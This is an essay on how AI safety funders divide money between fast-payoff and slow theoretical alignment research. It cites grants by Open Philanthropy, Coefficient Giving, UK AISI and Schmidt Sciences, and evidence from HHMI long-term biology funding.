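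Open Philanthropy's main call for technical research in 2025 favoured fast work. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites, including ways to make models misbehave, tests of safeguards against hostile AI, and practical uses of interpretability. It set a higher bar for three others: models designed to be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. A typical project would last six months to two years.

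The bar may be higher because conceptual proposals are hard to judge, rather than because of short timelines. Open Philanthropy warned that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. It also wanted some fundamental research, because it expected many current safeguards to fail once AI systems could outsmart people. One of the eight favourites was a mathematical problem of this kind: using a model's internal structure to estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to find by testing.

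Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to theory. In 2026 it gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist. Resolution brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. Resolution aims for more confidence in AI systems than testing can give, and its plan depends partly on automated research progressing fast enough. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution seeks to recruit theorists who agree with "the need to move quickly".

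Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, is setting it up. The grant took 12 days from the first conversation.

How much of the 2026 money went to slow work depends mostly on how one classifies Resolution. If both grants count as slow, they make up at most 17% of the year's commitments. If Resolution counts as fast because it expects AI to do much of the research, slow work received about 1%, plus any smaller grants. The 17% is close to the 19% in the table for η at 0.3, but the comparison is loose because the total also includes money for security and training. Under either classification, the money for theory is concentrated in Resolution, which is relying on AI to save it time.

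UK AISI's Alignment Project supported a wider range of work that looked slow, with far less money. The project began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and had £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution, partly for conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies. AISI said it deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated. The 60 grants averaged £450,000. One went to economists studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control, and another went to Stanford physicists with a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict.

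In February, UK AISI said applications for the next round would open in the summer, but the later version of its *The Alignment Project* says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Several members of the team that ran the project now work at Resolution, so the field's two most prominent bets on alignment theory relied partly on the same few people.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly supports academics. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of the field's funders, it made 27 grants worth $10 million in 2025 and may give $20 million in 2026. The foundation's *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to over $5 million for larger ones, lasting one to three years.

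### Keeping a small team on each agenda

The cheapest hedge is to keep enough people on each slow agenda to preserve its knowledge and train others. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, six people on each of five agendas would cost $9 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Six is an illustrative number, and some agendas may need more.

Coefficient Giving has had good results from small, early grants. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) says many of its most important grantees didn't look important at first, and gives the example of a $250,000 grant to what became MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers. But Coefficient Giving chose that example knowing how it turned out, so a list of every small grant it made in the same years would be better evidence.

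A small team can disappear easily. When grant renewals came late, American laboratories with a single grant lost people, while those with several didn't. A team of six therefore probably needs two funders or grants that end in different years, and researchers on neglected agendas often have neither. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, was going through a transition in 2026, and a bulletin warned applicants of possible delays.

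### Would longer grants help?

A two-year grant pushes researchers towards work that can show results within two years. The best evidence about longer, more flexible funding comes from American biology. During the period studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funded selected scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and usually renewed them at least once. Those it didn't renew got two more years of funding while they wound down. The NIH usually funded a specified project for three to five years and might not renew it if early results were poor.

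Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They tracked how each group's output changed, giving more weight to NIH scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group. HHMI support appeared to raise the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

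The HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than the least-cited work they had produced before their appointment. This is consistent with their taking more risks, and it makes it less likely that HHMI had just picked people who were about to succeed anyway. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe "short-term failure will not be punished".

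The study can't show how much of the benefit came from the length of the grants, because HHMI also gave its scientists more money and more freedom. The scientists were also an elite group with secure jobs and successful laboratories. A long grant might do less for someone who has just finished a doctorate and has to think about the next job.

Grants for safety research are much shorter than HHMI's. The 2025 and 2026 calls limit grant length, and even Coefficient Giving's largest renewals last two or three years. Redwood Research's is over $70 million for the next two years, and Epoch AI's is $68 million for three. Neither organisation mainly does slow work, but a group that needs six years to develop a theory of agency would have to win one or two renewals on these terms, probably before it had much to show.

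Five-year grants would leave funders with less flexibility. If powerful AI arrives in the second year, three years of money will be committed to a plan that may no longer make sense. A funder could reduce this risk by guaranteeing the researchers' salaries but leaving them free to change the project, as HHMI's scientists were.

### Letting funders specialise

Ord's suggestion that people plan for different arrival dates also applies to funders, and it follows from the allocation formula. Each funder should look at what the others have left out, because what matters is how the whole field's money is divided. Suppose a field will spend $100 million, and other funders have already put $75 million into fast work and $5 million into slow work. A funder with the last $20 million who thinks slow work should get 27% of the total should spend all $20 million on slow work, since that would still bring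 its share to only 25%.

Specialising also protects the field when a popular forecast is wrong. If one funder plans for 2028 and another for 2038, a single influential report can't change both budgets.

Coefficient Giving does some of this hedging internally. One team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams are organised by subject and hedge across a range of dates. Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if the technology arrives much later.

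But teams inside one organisation still share leaders and a source of money, and the field has had few other large funders. Totals calculated from the bulletin's figures, many of which are best guesses, suggest that Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed funding in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to about 56% in 2026, because Longview Philanthropy may direct $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million. With more large funders, specialising is more realistic than it was a year ago.

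Hedging could also go wrong if every funder assumes somebody else is covering the slow agendas, or if several rush to fill the same gap. Funders could avoid both problems by publishing how much they spend on work due within two years, within five, and later. These figures would also help show whether the safety community is only hedging against AI's early arrival or betting on it, as Ord fears in the Forethought essay.

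### Deciding in advance when to expand or stop

A funder can write down at the start what would lead it to expand a research agenda or stop funding it. For example, a funder supporting a five-year attempt to define manipulation mathematically might promise to double the team if an independent group uses the team's definition to prove something new. It might stop funding the work if a serious counterexample has stood for 18 months and nobody has a plausible fix. It could also release money for computing once AI agents pass a particular test of open-ended research.

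Such conditions make it harder to keep a project going out of loyalty or to drop it because of one alarming forecast. They also make clear that stopping is an option, which ARIA's first programme director hadn't realised.

There is little direct evidence that written conditions improve research funding. Cook and Corlouer's model gives some indirect support. It includes an "AGI fire alarm", a moment when funders learn exactly when AGI will arrive. When funders could spend 10% of their money in the six months after the alarm, the model's measure of success was 36% higher than without an alarm. When they could spend 20% within a year, it was 56% higher. Real warnings will be much less clear, so these figures are too optimistic. But even with a perfect warning, a funder with no plan would find it hard to spend a tenth of its money well in six months.

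Badly chosen funding conditions could do harm. Most slow agendas would fail an early test of usefulness on current models. If all funders tie their conditions to the same forecast, they will all withdraw at the same time. Conditions tied to the state of the research avoid this, as long as the people who judge them understand the subject and don't depend on it for their income.

### Paying for work that others can pick up

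Some results stay useful after the team that produced them has gone. A definition, a library of checked proofs or a set of test cases can help the next group, even if that group is made up of AI systems. For example, the proof tools that seL4's developers made could help verify other kernels.

RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* describes a new group that wants to produce this kind of result for AI safety. Its founders include cryptographers, whose field replaced vague ideas of secrecy with exact definitions and built systems that provably meet them. The group plans to publish definitions of safety, proofs that some goals are impossible under stated assumptions, and studies of whether guarantees still hold when people combine safe parts into a larger system.

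Impossibility proofs may be an especially good use of funds, because they save later researchers from repeating a hopeless attempt. RESI also predicts that definitions and working designs will develop together, since a new design can show what the definition should have been. A funder who paid only for definitions might therefore get worse definitions.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call included benchmarks for interpretability, which are sets of tasks that a good method should be able to solve. Benchmarks can outlast any one method, so they are reasonable to fund when a funder doesn't know which method will succeed. But researchers may spend years improving a score that doesn't track understanding, as happened with sparse autoencoders. This work also needs a little money every year, because someone has to maintain libraries and correct faulty benchmarks.

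### Does protected funding keep dead ideas alive?

Guaranteed funding gives an agenda's researchers less reason to admit that it has failed. They usually know the most about it, so a funder who asks them whether to continue will hear good arguments for continuing. Protecting phlogiston chemists or the makers of Lisp machines forever would have been a waste, and the HHMI results suggest that even a very good scheme funds more failures.

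A funder can limit waste by reserving money for a research question and letting teams compete to work on it. If the first team's approach to defining goals has failed after five years, the funder can give the money to a team with a different approach, along with a written account of what went wrong. The funder can also set a fixed limit on spending for protected agendas. If that limit is 5% of the budget, being wrong about most of them is acceptable as long as one turns out to matter.

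The more serious objection is that the money could have gone to urgent work. With η at 0.3, moving 5% of the budget to slow agendas reduces the results of fast work by only 1.5%. If returns to fast work are nearly constant, the loss is almost the full 5%, and slow agendas would need to be several times as valuable to justify the move. Returns could be nearly constant now if many excellent projects on current models are waiting for money.

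Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, also gives a reason to worry more about AI arriving early than late. In his model, a funder who was almost sure of medium timelines did 40% better after switching to short ones and changing its spending to match. Switching from short to medium timelines gave only a 20% improvement, so spending too slowly did about twice as much harm in the model as spending too fast. But Cook compared how fast to spend, and a funder can spend quickly on slow research, so his result would favor starting a six-year project this year rather than next.

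Money may not be the main constraint. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff shortage limits its impact most. If so, slow agendas hold back urgent work mainly by taking up researchers and grantmakers. The effect is large if the researchers would otherwise be testing next year's models, and small if they are mathematicians who would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety, the kind Tsimerman's institute hopes to recruit.
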